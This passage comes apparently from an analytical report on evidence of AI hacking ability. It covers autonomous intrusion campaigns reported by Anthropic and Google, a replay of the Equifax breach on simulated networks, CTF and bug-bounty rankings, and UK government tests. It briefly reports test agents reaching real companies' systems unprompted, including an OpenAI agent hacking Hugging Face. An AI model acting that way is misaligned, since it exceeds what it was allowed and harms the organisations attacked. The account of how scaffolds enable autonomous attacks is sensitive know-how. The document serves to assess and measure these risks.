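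The hacktivist got into a third of their targets, while the Chinese-speaking group got into at least 6 percent. This difference should not be attributed to autonomy, because the hacktivist attacked political parties, media and think tanks, often through their websites, while the other group's targets included government agencies and technology companies. What Anthropic counts as "internal access" may also vary, from one mailbox to an organisation's whole network.

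Anthropic places three of the five operations (GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029) at the autonomous end of its range. Their agents explored networks, broke in and stole data from several victims in parallel, for hours or days at a time, with little supervision. In about 34 hours, agents in GTG-50014 did nearly all the work of extracting session data that covered more than 40 corporate customers. But Anthropic says people across the cases still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them.

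One of these operations also raises doubt about Google's "first". GTG-50020 had a pipeline whose agents looked for flaws in a target's web applications and exploited them in the same run, without human supervision. As described, this closely resembles what Google announced two months later, and both would count as unattended operation, though the system Google described could start from a newly published patch instead of a chosen target. Vanderlee was speaking only of cases that Google had identified. Anthropic doesn't say whether the pipeline ever broke into a target, so Google's case may still be the first known success.

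More autonomy didn't always mean more harm. Anthropic says a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. The company thinks autonomy mainly reduces the effort an attack takes, so targets that used to be too much trouble become worth attacking. The hacktivist case fits this view well, since one person pursued 42 organisations and built a search engine to expose people linked to a political movement.

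Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The safeguards may well explain the difference, but Anthropic didn't release Mythos until April, partway through the period.

Another kind of incident occurred in summer 2026, when test agents reached real companies' systems without anyone directing them there. In one case, which Otto mentions, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face.

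### Who reported these cases

All the companies behind these reports sell AI models, security products or both. Google sells both, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published on the same day as its November report, promoted a Gemini-based defence product alongside the news about autonomous attacks. Palo Alto Networks lists its own products in Unit 42's report. GreyNoise and Huntress sell security services, and Anthropic sells the models that the attackers in its report used.

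As with Anthropic's 2025 report, these interests are more reason to doubt the framing, such as Google's "critical inflection point", than the findings. Google could have cited a six-hour campaign in September as an autonomous attack, but it said that it hadn't seen any. Unit 42 likewise published a log in which the agent failed.

### Why more zero-days need not mean more AI

Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026. According to Otto, the average had been 11 a month earlier in 2026 and eight a month in 2025. If the rate were still 11 and the flaws turned up independently, a month with 22 or more would occur by chance about once in 400 months. But zero-days often come in groups. For example, attackers used the two PaperCut flaws together, and these probably account for two of the 22.

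The number of exploited zero-days also varied from year to year before anyone reported autonomous agents. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of 2025, counts 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Eleven a month would be 132 a year, well above that range, so the increase in 2026 looks real.

It is much less clear how much of the increase is due to AI. The count doesn't record how an attacker found a flaw, and it includes only exploitation that somebody noticed. If defenders get better at spotting attacks, perhaps with AI's help, the count rises even if the number of attacks stays the same. AI can also lower the count by helping software makers find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Estimating AI's share would require evidence of how attackers developed each exploit, such as the code and logs from their servers.

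The zero-day count also excludes the kind of attack that Google reported in November. Because exploit_agent works from published patches, the software's maker already knows about the flaws, so they are no longer zero-days. Google expects attackers to find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws. If Google is right, autonomous hacking could grow considerably without increasing the number of zero-days.

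## Replaying the Equifax breach in a test network

In 2017, long before anyone built exploit_agent, attackers got into Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, through a published but unpatched flaw. They compromised the data of about 147 million customers, according to CIO Dive. TechRadar notes that official reports later documented the company's weaknesses and the layout of its network. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic used these reports to build a working copy of the network.

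Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, had language models attack this copy and nine other simulated networks. The advantage of replaying a historical breach over inventing an exercise is that people actually completed the attack, against weaknesses that a large company had. The drawback is that the breach is famous, so the training data of any model trained on internet text probably includes descriptions of it.

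### The ten networks

The Equifax copy has 50 machines, including 48 databases with files to steal. A second network, with 45 machines, is based more loosely on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline operator, and also borrows from other attacks on industrial systems. The other eight networks have between 25 and 40 machines each. Two imitate common corporate layouts, and six use simpler layouts from earlier research. The goal in the Colonial Pipeline network is to reach the machines that control physical equipment. In the other nine networks, including the Equifax copy, the goal is to copy out all the critical data.

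The models started outside the network on an attacker's computer, so they had to gain initial access themselves. They received the goal and the range of addresses to attack, but no information about the machines at those addresses. Nobody helped them after that.

The researchers tested six models: Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. All six are now far behind the best models. The researchers also wanted to test o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, but a safeguard on its public interface prevented it from carrying out attacks.

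### Results with and without the scaffold

Singer and colleagues first gave three leading models an ordinary computer with standard attack tools. Each model made five attempts on each network, for a total of 150. No model completed an attack, and only Sonnet 3.5 partly succeeded, copying one of 25 files in one attempt.

The researchers also tried PentestGPT, an earlier system in which a model suggests steps and a person carries them out. It achieved nothing in 30 attempts. But the person followed only its explicit instructions, so the result is weak evidence of what an expert could do with its help.

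To find out why the models failed, the researchers compared their commands with a successful attack on two of the networks. Depending on the model and network, 28 to 81 percent of the commands could not have helped. Another 9 to 32 percent were relevant but contained mistakes. Only 235 commands were both relevant and correct, and 229 of those just located machines.

The researchers then added a scaffold called Incalmo, which turns each general step a model chooses into specific commands and runs them. Each of the six models again had five attempts per network, each limited to 75 minutes. This time, models reached every goal in five of the ten networks, some but not all goals in four, and none in one. On the Equifax copy, all six models stole some data and four stole all of it.

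The paper's abstract combines the five full and four partial successes in its claim that models can "successfully autonomously execute" attacks in nine of ten networks. By this standard, an agent succeeds if it copies one of 48 files. That is a defensible definition of a breach, since one file may be enough to ruin a company, but it is much less demanding than repeating the Equifax breach.

The totals also reflect the best result from many attempts. A network counts as fully compromised if any of the six models reached every goal in any of its five attempts, so each network faced 30 attempts. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of complete success, at least one would succeed about 79 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). Singer and colleagues chose the best result because real attackers can also try again. This makes sense for an attacker whom nobody is watching, but on a monitored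 network, a failed first attempt may well prevent a second.

The models rarely achieved complete success reliably. Haiku 3.5 reached every goal in all five attempts on the Colonial Pipeline network, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in four of five on the Equifax copy. No other pairing of model and network succeeded nearly as often. Partial success was more consistent, with both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 achieving it in every attempt on five of the ten networks.

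The researchers also measured how far the models got by dividing the Equifax attack into 246 states, such as having found a certain machine or copied its data. Four models reached more than 99 percent of these states with the scaffold and two states, or 0.8 percent, without it.

The task is shorter than the figure of 246 suggests. Most of the states come from repeating a few moves on one database after another, because the login details for all 48 databases were on a single web server. If an agent needed 246 independent steps and got each one right 95 percent of the time, it would complete the attack in about three attempts per million. If it needed only five, it would succeed 77 percent of the time. The Equifax attack is closer to the second case, because an agent that can empty one database can usually empty the rest in the same way.

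### How much of the skill was in the software

SecurityInfoWatch's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds LLMs Capable of Autonomous Cyberattack Execution* (2025) describes attacks "without human intervention". No one intervened while the attacks were running, so they count as unattended operation. But the researchers had contributed a lot beforehand by hand-writing a small library of five working exploits matched to known flaws. When a model decided to attack a machine, the scaffold identified the flaw and exploited it. Anthropic writes that this step required no "pattern recognition or domain knowledge" from the model.

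A model can therefore choose every step of an attack without knowing how to carry out any of them, if somebody has built that knowledge into its tools. The attackers behind GTG-1002 had also built a scaffold in advance, and Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 percent did not include that work either.

The researchers removed parts of the scaffold to test which ones mattered. In one version, they removed the part that translated plans into commands and gave the models 19 of the smaller actions it was built from, including working exploits. No model reached a single goal on any of the ten networks. This suggests that the models' main problem was combining actions into a working attack, which the scaffold had done for them, rather than a lack of exploits.

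Model size mattered much less than the scaffold. With the scaffold, Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 files on a network where the larger Sonnet 3.5 had copied only one without it. Small models with the scaffold reached every goal in five networks, while large models without it did so in none.

The choice of model still mattered, because results differed even when the models used the same scaffold. The models also failed in ways that look like poor planning. In many of the partial successes, a model reached one goal and stopped, although it could have queried the scaffold for other routes. In the one network where all six failed, the models needed to search again after they got inside, but the best of them went after other targets instead.

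These comparisons measure how much the scaffold helps a model, but measuring the model's own contribution would require replacing it with an ordinary program that tries each available option in turn. Such a program might do quite well on networks this small. The scaffold already finds possible routes by exhaustive search, which the researchers consider sufficient at this size.

More recent evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a 2026 test in which Booz Allen, a consulting firm, had 18 models try to break into a corporate network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded unaided. When the firm then gave attack software to a model that had ranked 15th, that model matched Mythos.

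This complicates basing safeguards on a ranking of models, since an attacker can make up for a weaker model with better software. Access to good models still mattered in the Carnegie Mellon study. In a later version of the paper, Singer and colleagues also tested open-weight models but got meaningful results only from closed ones. That advantage may not have lasted, since by May 2026 the attacker whose logs Unit 42 recovered was running an agent on DeepSeek.

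### Newer models without the scaffold

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it tested several Claude models on nine of these networks with standard tools and no scaffold. According to Anthropic's documentation for the model, at least one model obtained a critical asset in four of the networks, and none did in the other five. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the earlier models on almost every measure.

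In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's follow-up post from January 2026, which reported that Sonnet 4.5 could now steal all the simulated personal information in the Equifax copy using only standard, open-source tools. So newer models succeed without the scaffold on some of the same networks, but only a minority.

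| Models and tools | Networks | At least one goal reached | Every goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models from the original study, standard tools | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Six models, scaffold without its translation into commands | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Six models, full scaffold | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude models up to Sonnet 4.5, standard tools | 9 | 4 | At least 1 |

Sonnet 3.5 searched its own computer, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up without looking at the target. Sonnet 4.5 surveyed the target in about two minutes, then recognised the flaw and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. The newer model supplied the knowledge that the researchers had previously written into the scaffold.

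But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on the Equifax copy in only two of five attempts, which is compatible with any true success rate between about 5 and 85 percent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether both successful attempts took all the data. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, had taken all of it in four of five attempts with the scaffold. With so few attempts the difference could be luck, but there is no sign that the newer model was more reliable than the older one with its scaffold.

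Anthropic called the failures on five networks a "critical gap" in Sonnet 4.5's ability to run attacks mostly by itself, and argued that this significantly reduced the risk of catastrophic harm. That conclusion is sound for the model alone but less reassuring about attackers, who can add a scaffold. Weaker models with a scaffold had already made at least some progress in nine of ten networks. Testing without one is a good way to find out what a model knows, but it can understate what people will achieve with it. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, writing that rapid improvement was making specialised scaffolds less necessary.

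Stronger models have since completed other simulated networks. *Section 3*, a summary of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in outside tests Mythos Preview was the first model to get through a private range from beginning to end. That range had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. *It was in the system card* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 was completing one of the British government's ranges in eight of ten attempts. These networks are different from the five that stopped Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't establish that newer models would get through those five, though it would be surprising if they still failed on all of them.

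### A breach that the models had read about

The Equifax flaw and exploits for it have been public since 2017. Anthropic itself says that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded by instantly recognising a known flaw and reproducing an existing exploit. Critics can reasonably ask whether the test measured the model's hacking ability or its memory of a published exploit.

The test is less reliable if the model remembered the Equifax breach itself than if it remembered only the flaw. Real attackers routinely look up published flaws, and a model that has memorised thousands of them is dangerous for that reason. But a model that remembered the breach could repeat the original attackers' steps instead of exploring the network. Its score would then be too high, because it would do worse on an unfamiliar network with the same flaw.

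The older models had presumably read about Equifax too, but without the scaffold they reached only two of the 246 states, so reading about the breach wasn't enough to repeat it. With the scaffold, Haiku 3.5 also took every file from a network whose layout came from academic research, so success was not limited to famous breaches. The scaffold supplied the exploits, so memory of them can't explain much of the scaffolded results.

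Memory probably played a larger part in Sonnet 4.5's unaided results. Besides the Equifax copy, Anthropic reports new successes for Sonnet 4.5 on two 30-machine networks that do not reproduce any historical breach. But their web servers run a vulnerable version of Apache Struts, the software that Equifax had failed to patch. This suggests that the model had learned to exploit Struts instead of memorising the story of one breach. These three networks appear to be among the four on which any Claude model succeeded. Several of the model's successes may therefore depend on the same knowledge, which would make them weaker evidence of general ability than the count of four implies.

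A better test would keep the Equifax layout but replace the flaw with one published after the model's training ended. If the model did equally well after reading a description of the new flaw, memory would not explain its success. Another test could keep the flaw and change the layout, to see whether the model had relied on knowing how the breach unfolded.

### Known flaws and missing defenders

The test is relevant even if some critics consider exploiting an unpatched flaw from 2017 too easy to count, because many real attackers do the same with newer flaws. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic attributed a large share of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Equifax's attackers got in months after the flaw became public, and attackers now move much faster, as the PaperCut campaign showed.

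The objection is stronger against using the success rate as a forecast. The researchers designed each network so that an attack could succeed, while a real attacker has no such guarantee. The agent in Unit 42's log, for example, never found a real system it could get into. The replay shows what an agent can do once a usable flaw exists, but not how often it will find one. Anthropic also notes that the researchers built some of the scaffold's tools with these scenarios in mind and that someone would have to add new ones to threaten real networks.

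The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Nobody was monitoring any of the ten networks, so agents could issue useless commands for over an hour without consequences. On a defended network, many of those commands might have raised an alarm, as might copying files from 48 databases in quick succession. Anthropic concedes that the missing defences made the networks easier to compromise. Only tests with defenders can show whether modern defences could stop such attacks, which Singer considers uncertain, according to SC Media's summary of a Cybersecurity Dive report.

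Singer and colleagues are also cautious about applying their results beyond the simulated networks. Companies treat the details of their networks as sensitive, so little is publicly known about what a typical one looks like. The researchers call their ten networks a "best effort attempt" at realism, based on public sources and earlier reports, and leave testing on a broader range of real corporate networks to future work. Equifax's network could be copied because the breach had led to public investigations. Networks that have kept attackers out are rarely documented this way, so replays of historical breaches will tend to feature networks that were easier to break into.

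## Hacking competitions and bug-bounty rankings

Public rankings in CTF competitions and on bug-bounty platforms compare AI agents with human hackers, which the replayed breaches on copied networks did not do. AI agents were doing well in both by June 2025, when one called XBOW took first place in the US ranking of HackerOne, a large bug-bounty platform.

### The 2025 competitions

In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, gave autonomous agents and human teams the same 20 puzzles. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20. This far exceeded the expectations of the organisers, who had aimed for a difficulty at which an older Palisade agent would solve about half.

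They had also made the contest easy for agents to enter. All the puzzles were about cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and competitors could solve them without contacting another machine. A week later, Palisade invited the same AI teams to Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger and more varied Hack The Box contest. CAI, the best agent in the first contest, solved only 20 of the 62 puzzles. Palisade's own three agents solved between two and five, partly because about two-thirds of the puzzles required contact with other machines and Palisade's scaffold wasn't designed for that.

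Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in 2025. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), this began when Keane Lucas, who tests Claude's hacking abilities for the company, entered it on a whim in PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students. These are the main results from that year in which an AI solved at least one puzzle:

| Contest | Time allowed | Teams | AI's rank | Puzzles solved | Human help during play |
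|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans (CAI) | 48 hours | 403 | 20th | 19 of 20 | None |
| AI vs. Humans (Claude) | 48 hours | 403 | 30th | 19 of 20 | Started the agent, 32 minutes late |
| Cyber Apocalypse (CAI) | 21–26 March | 8,129 | 859th | 20 of 62 | None reported |
| PicoCTF (Claude) | 7–17 March | 10,460 | 297th | 32 of 41 | Entered some puzzles by hand |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (Claude) | 24–26 June | About 180 | 39th | 15 of 30 | Minimal, according to Axios |

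Claude solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON CTF qualifier, two of the hardest contests. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none, so Claude tied with most entrants there but was far behind the best.

Human help sometimes slowed the agent down. During PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into a chat window and discussing them with it. It went much faster once it had direct access to security tools.

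Petrov and Volkov used the Cyber Apocalypse results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI completes at a given success rate. They found that agents had an even chance of solving puzzles that took the median participant about an hour. That figure is rough because Hack The Box timed people from opening a puzzle to submitting the flag. The times leave out everyone who gave up and include any breaks taken by those who solved the puzzle.

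### How speed and inactive teams lift a rank

Four agents in the AI vs. Humans contest solved the same 19 puzzles, yet they finished anywhere from 20th to 33rd, because the faster team ranks higher when two have solved equally many. Claude's late start cost it several places. The researcher responsible was moving into a new apartment, and Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if he had launched it on time. (Anthropic adds that this would have made it the best AI team, which doesn't fit Palisade's table, where two other agents came 20th and 21st.)

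Speed helps an agent less once other teams solve puzzles that it can't. According to *Cybersecurity AI*, CAI was in sixth place after three hours, when its makers paused it. It finished 20th. The teams that overtook it had presumably solved the last puzzle, which no AI team solved. According to Anthropic, about 14 percent of human teams solved it, or roughly 21 of the 152 that solved any puzzle, so CAI probably finished just behind them. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) concluded that AI agents "can rival top hackers". They did in speed, but about 20 human teams solved more puzzles.

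Claude's result in the Airbnb contest is more extreme. It solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, and only two more over the next two days.

Agents are fast partly because one operator can run many copies at once. Suppose a contest has five hard puzzles and 20 easy ones, and each easy puzzle takes a person or an agent one hour. Four people who split up the easy puzzles need five hours to solve them, while 20 copies of an agent need one hour. The agent then leads for hours even if it never solves a hard puzzle, and it would win a contest that had only easy puzzles.

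Counting inactive teams also makes ranks look better. One of Palisade's agents solved two of the 62 puzzles at Cyber Apocalypse and came 3,199th, in the top 39 percent of registered teams. More than half of those teams solved nothing, and among the 3,994 that solved at least one puzzle, the agent was in the bottom fifth. Counting only teams with at least one solution lowers CAI's result in that contest from the top 11 percent to the top 22 percent, and its result in AI vs. Humans from the top 5 percent to the top 13 percent.

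### Results from 2026

By spring 2026, agents could solve nearly everything in an easy-to-medium contest. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes that year's competition at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. Sixteen teams solved every puzzle, while only the winner had come close the year before. The top ten teams had fully automated the process, though the models still had trouble with a few puzzles that involved searching for public information. Include Security's player, who came fifth working alone in 2025, estimated that the same effort without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

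Shapira (2026) reports in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that 688 teams competed. The winner, Veria Labs, solved all 52 puzzles with a system that ran several models on each one at the same time. Fifteen other teams also solved all 52, so Veria Labs won on speed. Include Security's player used a $100-a-month subscription and occasionally steered the agent, and solved almost every puzzle but too slowly to make the top ten. At the top of such a contest, rank depends a good deal on how much computing a team can afford.

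These results no longer compare AI with unaided people, because so many human competitors use AI. The security firm OtterSec calls capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs) "pay-to-win" in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026). In *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), a former member of a top international team writes that many strong teams have stopped playing or play with far fewer people. If so, an AI could rise in the rankings without getting better. Some organisers have responded by banning AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* forbids even automatic code completion, on the grounds that language models are "too good at solving CTF challenges".

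NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, separated teams that used AI from those that didn't. Shapira counts 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams among the active entrants. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but the only team to solve all 36 was human-only. The best AI-assisted team solved 32.

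Neither finding settles which group is better. Teams chose whether to use AI, and more skilled teams may have been more likely to use it. Among the top 5 percent of teams, the advantage shrinks to 1.69 times, which suggests that differences in skill explain part of the larger gap. In another Hack The Box contest, held in 2026, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but only 54 teams did overall. The human victory is also weak evidence, because human-only teams outnumbered the others eight to one. If both groups were equally good, the best team would be human-only 89 percent of the time (958 ÷ 1,078).

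An "AI hacker" that the university KAIST helped to build competed in the Korean contest Codegate. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that it came 18th against 20 human teams in the 24-hour general final in July, and second against 20 people under 19 in the 12-hour junior final. The organisers had invited the AI, while the human finalists had come through a qualifying round with 3,333 participants, so even 18th place meant beating some strong teams. The two results mainly show how much a rank depends on the opponents. A subheading in 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes victory to combining several AI models, so the human teams had probably used AI themselves, and the ranks don't purely compare people with AI.

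DEF CON's CTF is still the most prestigious hacking competition, and its 2026 results don't include a rank for an unattended agent. According to CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026), 686 teams took part in the May qualifier, and the rules permitted AI assistance as long as people led the work. Blue Water won the August finals with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Finalists attack each other's systems while defending their own. Official play lasted about 16 hours over three days, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine people on the winning team. In its announcement, Georgia Tech credits the people and doesn't discuss what AI they used.

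Include Security wrote in April that AI by itself could not solve most puzzles at contests of this level. Stronger models have come out since then, so that may no longer be true.

AI has also competed as a defender. In March 2026, a team made up only of Claude agents came fifth of nine in a regional contest where students protect a network from human attackers. Claude had come sixth of nine the year before. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026), written by one of the attackers, reports that the agents completed more of the accompanying business tasks than all the student teams combined, but that judges considered over half of their answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. The students also had to protect some physical equipment that the agents did not.

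### Puzzles compared with intrusions

Solving a puzzle is easier than a comparable task in a real system, partly because, as in the replayed breaches, a solution always exists and failed attempts alert nobody. Most puzzles are also small. Include Security gives the example of a 200-line encryption program, while the systems it tests for clients can have millions of lines of code.

The other differences that Include Security lists matter more to its own business than to criminals. A professional tester has to look for many flaws, stay within the permitted scope and explain the findings to the client, whereas an intruder may need only one way in, ignores the scope and writes no report. In these respects, a break-in resembles a CTF more than professional testing does. But intruders also have to avoid detection and usually have to complete several stages in a row, which CTFs rarely test. The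 CTF suite and the simulated multi-step attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore provide different information.

Live contests have one advantage over the published puzzle collections that many developers use for testing: the puzzles are new, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Shapira describes a study, CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4 percent of the puzzles in a published collection but only 6.3 percent in five live contests. The live puzzles may have been harder, but copying does occur. When the researchers gave one agent web search on the published collection, they found 63 cases in which it had copied a flag directly. New puzzles don't eliminate the problem, because the easier ones are often variations on old ideas.

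### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

In a bug bounty, unlike a puzzle contest, nobody knows in advance whether a system has a flaw. The start-up XBOW makes an AI tester for web applications, also called XBOW. After testing it on CTF puzzles and open-source programs, the company entered it on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, where it reached the top of the US ranking in June 2025.

HackerOne awards reputation points for the number and complexity of the valid flaws a hunter reports, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*. It also scores each flaw's impact from 1 to 50, based on severity and reach. Because points accumulate, a hunter can reach the top of the rankings with many modest findings. In a hypothetical case, a hunter with 400 flaws worth 10 points each would beat one with 70 flaws worth 50 points each, by 4,000 points to 3,500.

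Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW's record resembled that of hunters who make their living by finding many small bugs. He said its score of around 17 reflected a focus on low- to medium-severity flaws. CyberScoop calls this a reputation score, but it makes more sense as an average on the 50-point impact scale. Prins said tools like XBOW "excel in volume" but not yet in business impact.

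The ranking covers a limited period, and hackers can receive points long after doing the work, when an organisation accepts their report. As a newcomer, XBOW had no reports from previous quarters awaiting a decision, so it was surprised to come first.

### How many of the reports were confirmed

In XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the company says that it submitted nearly 1,060 reports and that the organisations confirmed every one as a real security issue. Its own breakdown contradicts this:

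| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The organisation fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The organisation acknowledged the flaw but had not fixed it |
| New or pending | 158 | The organisation had not yet decided |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The organisation did not treat the finding as a flaw it had to fix |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report was invalid or XBOW withdrew it |

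These add up to 1,044, leaving about 16 reports unexplained. Organisations had accepted 433 reports as valid and new, or 41 percent. Leaving out the undecided reports raises the share to 49 percent. Most duplicates presumably describe real flaws too, and counting them as correct raises it to 72 percent. The 72 percent figure is the fairest measure of how often XBOW was right, while the 49 percent figure better reflects how often it told an organisation something new.

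Some of the "informative" reports may also have been technically correct. XBOW says many went to programmes whose rules exclude certain kinds of flaw, such as those in another company's software.

NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives a different total, 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's categories. It may be a count from another date or of another subset.

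XBOW also published a severity split for the previous 90 days, with 54 critical flaws, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. The split covers 885 reports, but organisations had accepted only 433 in total, so at least 452 of the rated reports were duplicates, undecided or not accepted. The accepted flaws could have been more or less severe on average than the full set. The split therefore does not necessarily contradict Prins's description, even though a third of the ratings are high or critical.

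### What people did

XBOW says its tester requires "no human input", which is roughly true of the search for a flaw. Oege de Moor, the company's founder, told CyberScoop that someone gives the system a web address and perhaps login details, and it then works alone until it reports its results. In the terms used for intrusions, a person chooses the target and the system operates unattended.

Choosing among the hundreds of thousands of potential targets on HackerOne took considerable work. XBOW's staff built software that scored targets by how promising they looked and grouped near-identical sites, so that the system didn't waste time on copies. The staff used language models to read each programme's rules but had to correct some of the results by hand. One programme didn't allow automated scanners, so it expelled XBOW.

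HackerOne's policy on automated tools required XBOW's security team to review each finding before submission, so the ranking measures the system together with its reviewers. XBOW doesn't disclose how many findings the reviewers rejected. Engineers also adjusted the system when it needed more than 100 attempts at a task.

### Why ordinary software checks the findings

False positives, or reported flaws that don't exist, are a serious problem for any tool that searches this widely. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 pages, 100 of which have a flaw. It finds 90 of the flaws but also reports a flaw on 5 percent of the sound pages, which adds 495 false positives. Only about 15 percent of its findings are then real (90 ÷ 585). If a separate check removes 99 percent of the false positives and keeps every real flaw, about 95 percent of the remaining findings are real.

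A language model is a poor choice for this check because whatever caused one model to report a nonexistent flaw may cause another to confirm it. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who works on XBOW, said he hoped he had given his audience plenty of reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". He recommends deterministic checks, which use ordinary software that gives the same answer every time. For example, if XBOW reports that an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser, a program opens the page in a browser and checks whether the code runs. However, the company's post says a language model helps with some checks. De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw.

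These checks give XBOW a clear signal that it has succeeded, like the flag in a CTF, but they also limit what it can find. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, said that the flaws such systems find vary in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm with a program. Prins gave a contrasting example, a loophole in a company's workflow, where the software works as written but lets someone do something the company never intended. No simple program can recognise such a loophole, because recognising it depends on understanding what the company intended.

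Attackers can use the same method. With good automated checks, a group like GTG-1002 would need to verify fewer of its agent's claims by hand, at least for flaws that a program can confirm.

### After XBOW stopped competing

In August 2025, XBOW's head of security announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW had also ranked first globally for the second quarter (Waisman, 2025). He wrote that this had "decisively answered" whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one. XBOW would therefore stop pursuing the leaderboard and help customers test their software before release, though it would still try out experimental features on HackerOne.

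The company also had a financial reason to change course. De Moor had told CyberScoop that the bounties brought in less than the system cost to run.

HackerOne had begun to rank companies and individuals separately after complaints that it was unfair to compare a venture-funded firm with one person. Waisman doesn't specify which global list XBOW led. Because the lists are now separate, a 2026 ranking can't repeat the comparison that made XBOW famous. The individual list doesn't measure purely human performance either, since Prins said that lots of individual hunters already used AI. The CTF results are therefore the best 2026 comparisons between AI and people, despite their difficulties.

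### What a rank measures

A high rank shows that an agent produced more than the people who chose to compete with it. AI developers also choose whether to enter. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents to its first contest, and none accepted, though CAI's makers got in touch on their own initiative. Petrov and Volkov suspect that some of the start-ups had no need to prove themselves, or already had other credentials such as bug-bounty rankings. A firm with a weak agent has little reason to enter, so public results probably over-represent the better agents.

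On HackerOne, XBOW could also choose its targets, which had all agreed to be tested. Criminals who will accept any victim have a similar freedom, so the ranking is useful evidence about them. It is weaker evidence about spies such as GTG-1002, who want to get into particular organisations. In both cases, the evidence covers at most initial access, because bounty hunters normally stop after proving that a flaw exists.

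Organisers of capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions know how many puzzles each team failed to solve, but a bug-bounty ranking, like field reports, doesn't show how often XBOW failed. XBOW would have the same rank whether its 433 accepted reports came from testing 1,000 applications or 100,000.

The results of BountyBench, a test that Shapira describes, include failures as well as successes. The test contains 40 real flaws for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. With up to three attempts per flaw, the best agent at finding them found five, or 12.5 percent. When agents knew what the flaw was, the best at exploiting them succeeded with 67.5 percent. Newer models would probably score higher, but even an agent that misses seven out of eight flaws could top a bug-bounty ranking if it tried enough targets.

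## Government tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's technology department, has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It tests agents in simulated networks, where it can follow them from machine to machine and count every attempt, unlike in a bug bounty.

AISI normally runs its cyber tests with the developers' misuse filters off, to measure the most a model can do. It describes this as common practice among evaluators. The results are therefore relevant to attackers who get around the filters or use a model that has none, but they don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

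### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a suite of 96 separate tasks, similar to CTF puzzles, at four levels of difficulty. Tasks at the top level typically require at least ten years of cybersecurity experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time.

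The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported a slightly lower AISI score for the same model, 68.6 percent, and 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models is within the margin of error. Both scores would fit 105 attempts (for example, five at each of 21 tasks), in which case GPT-5.5 would have succeeded three more times.

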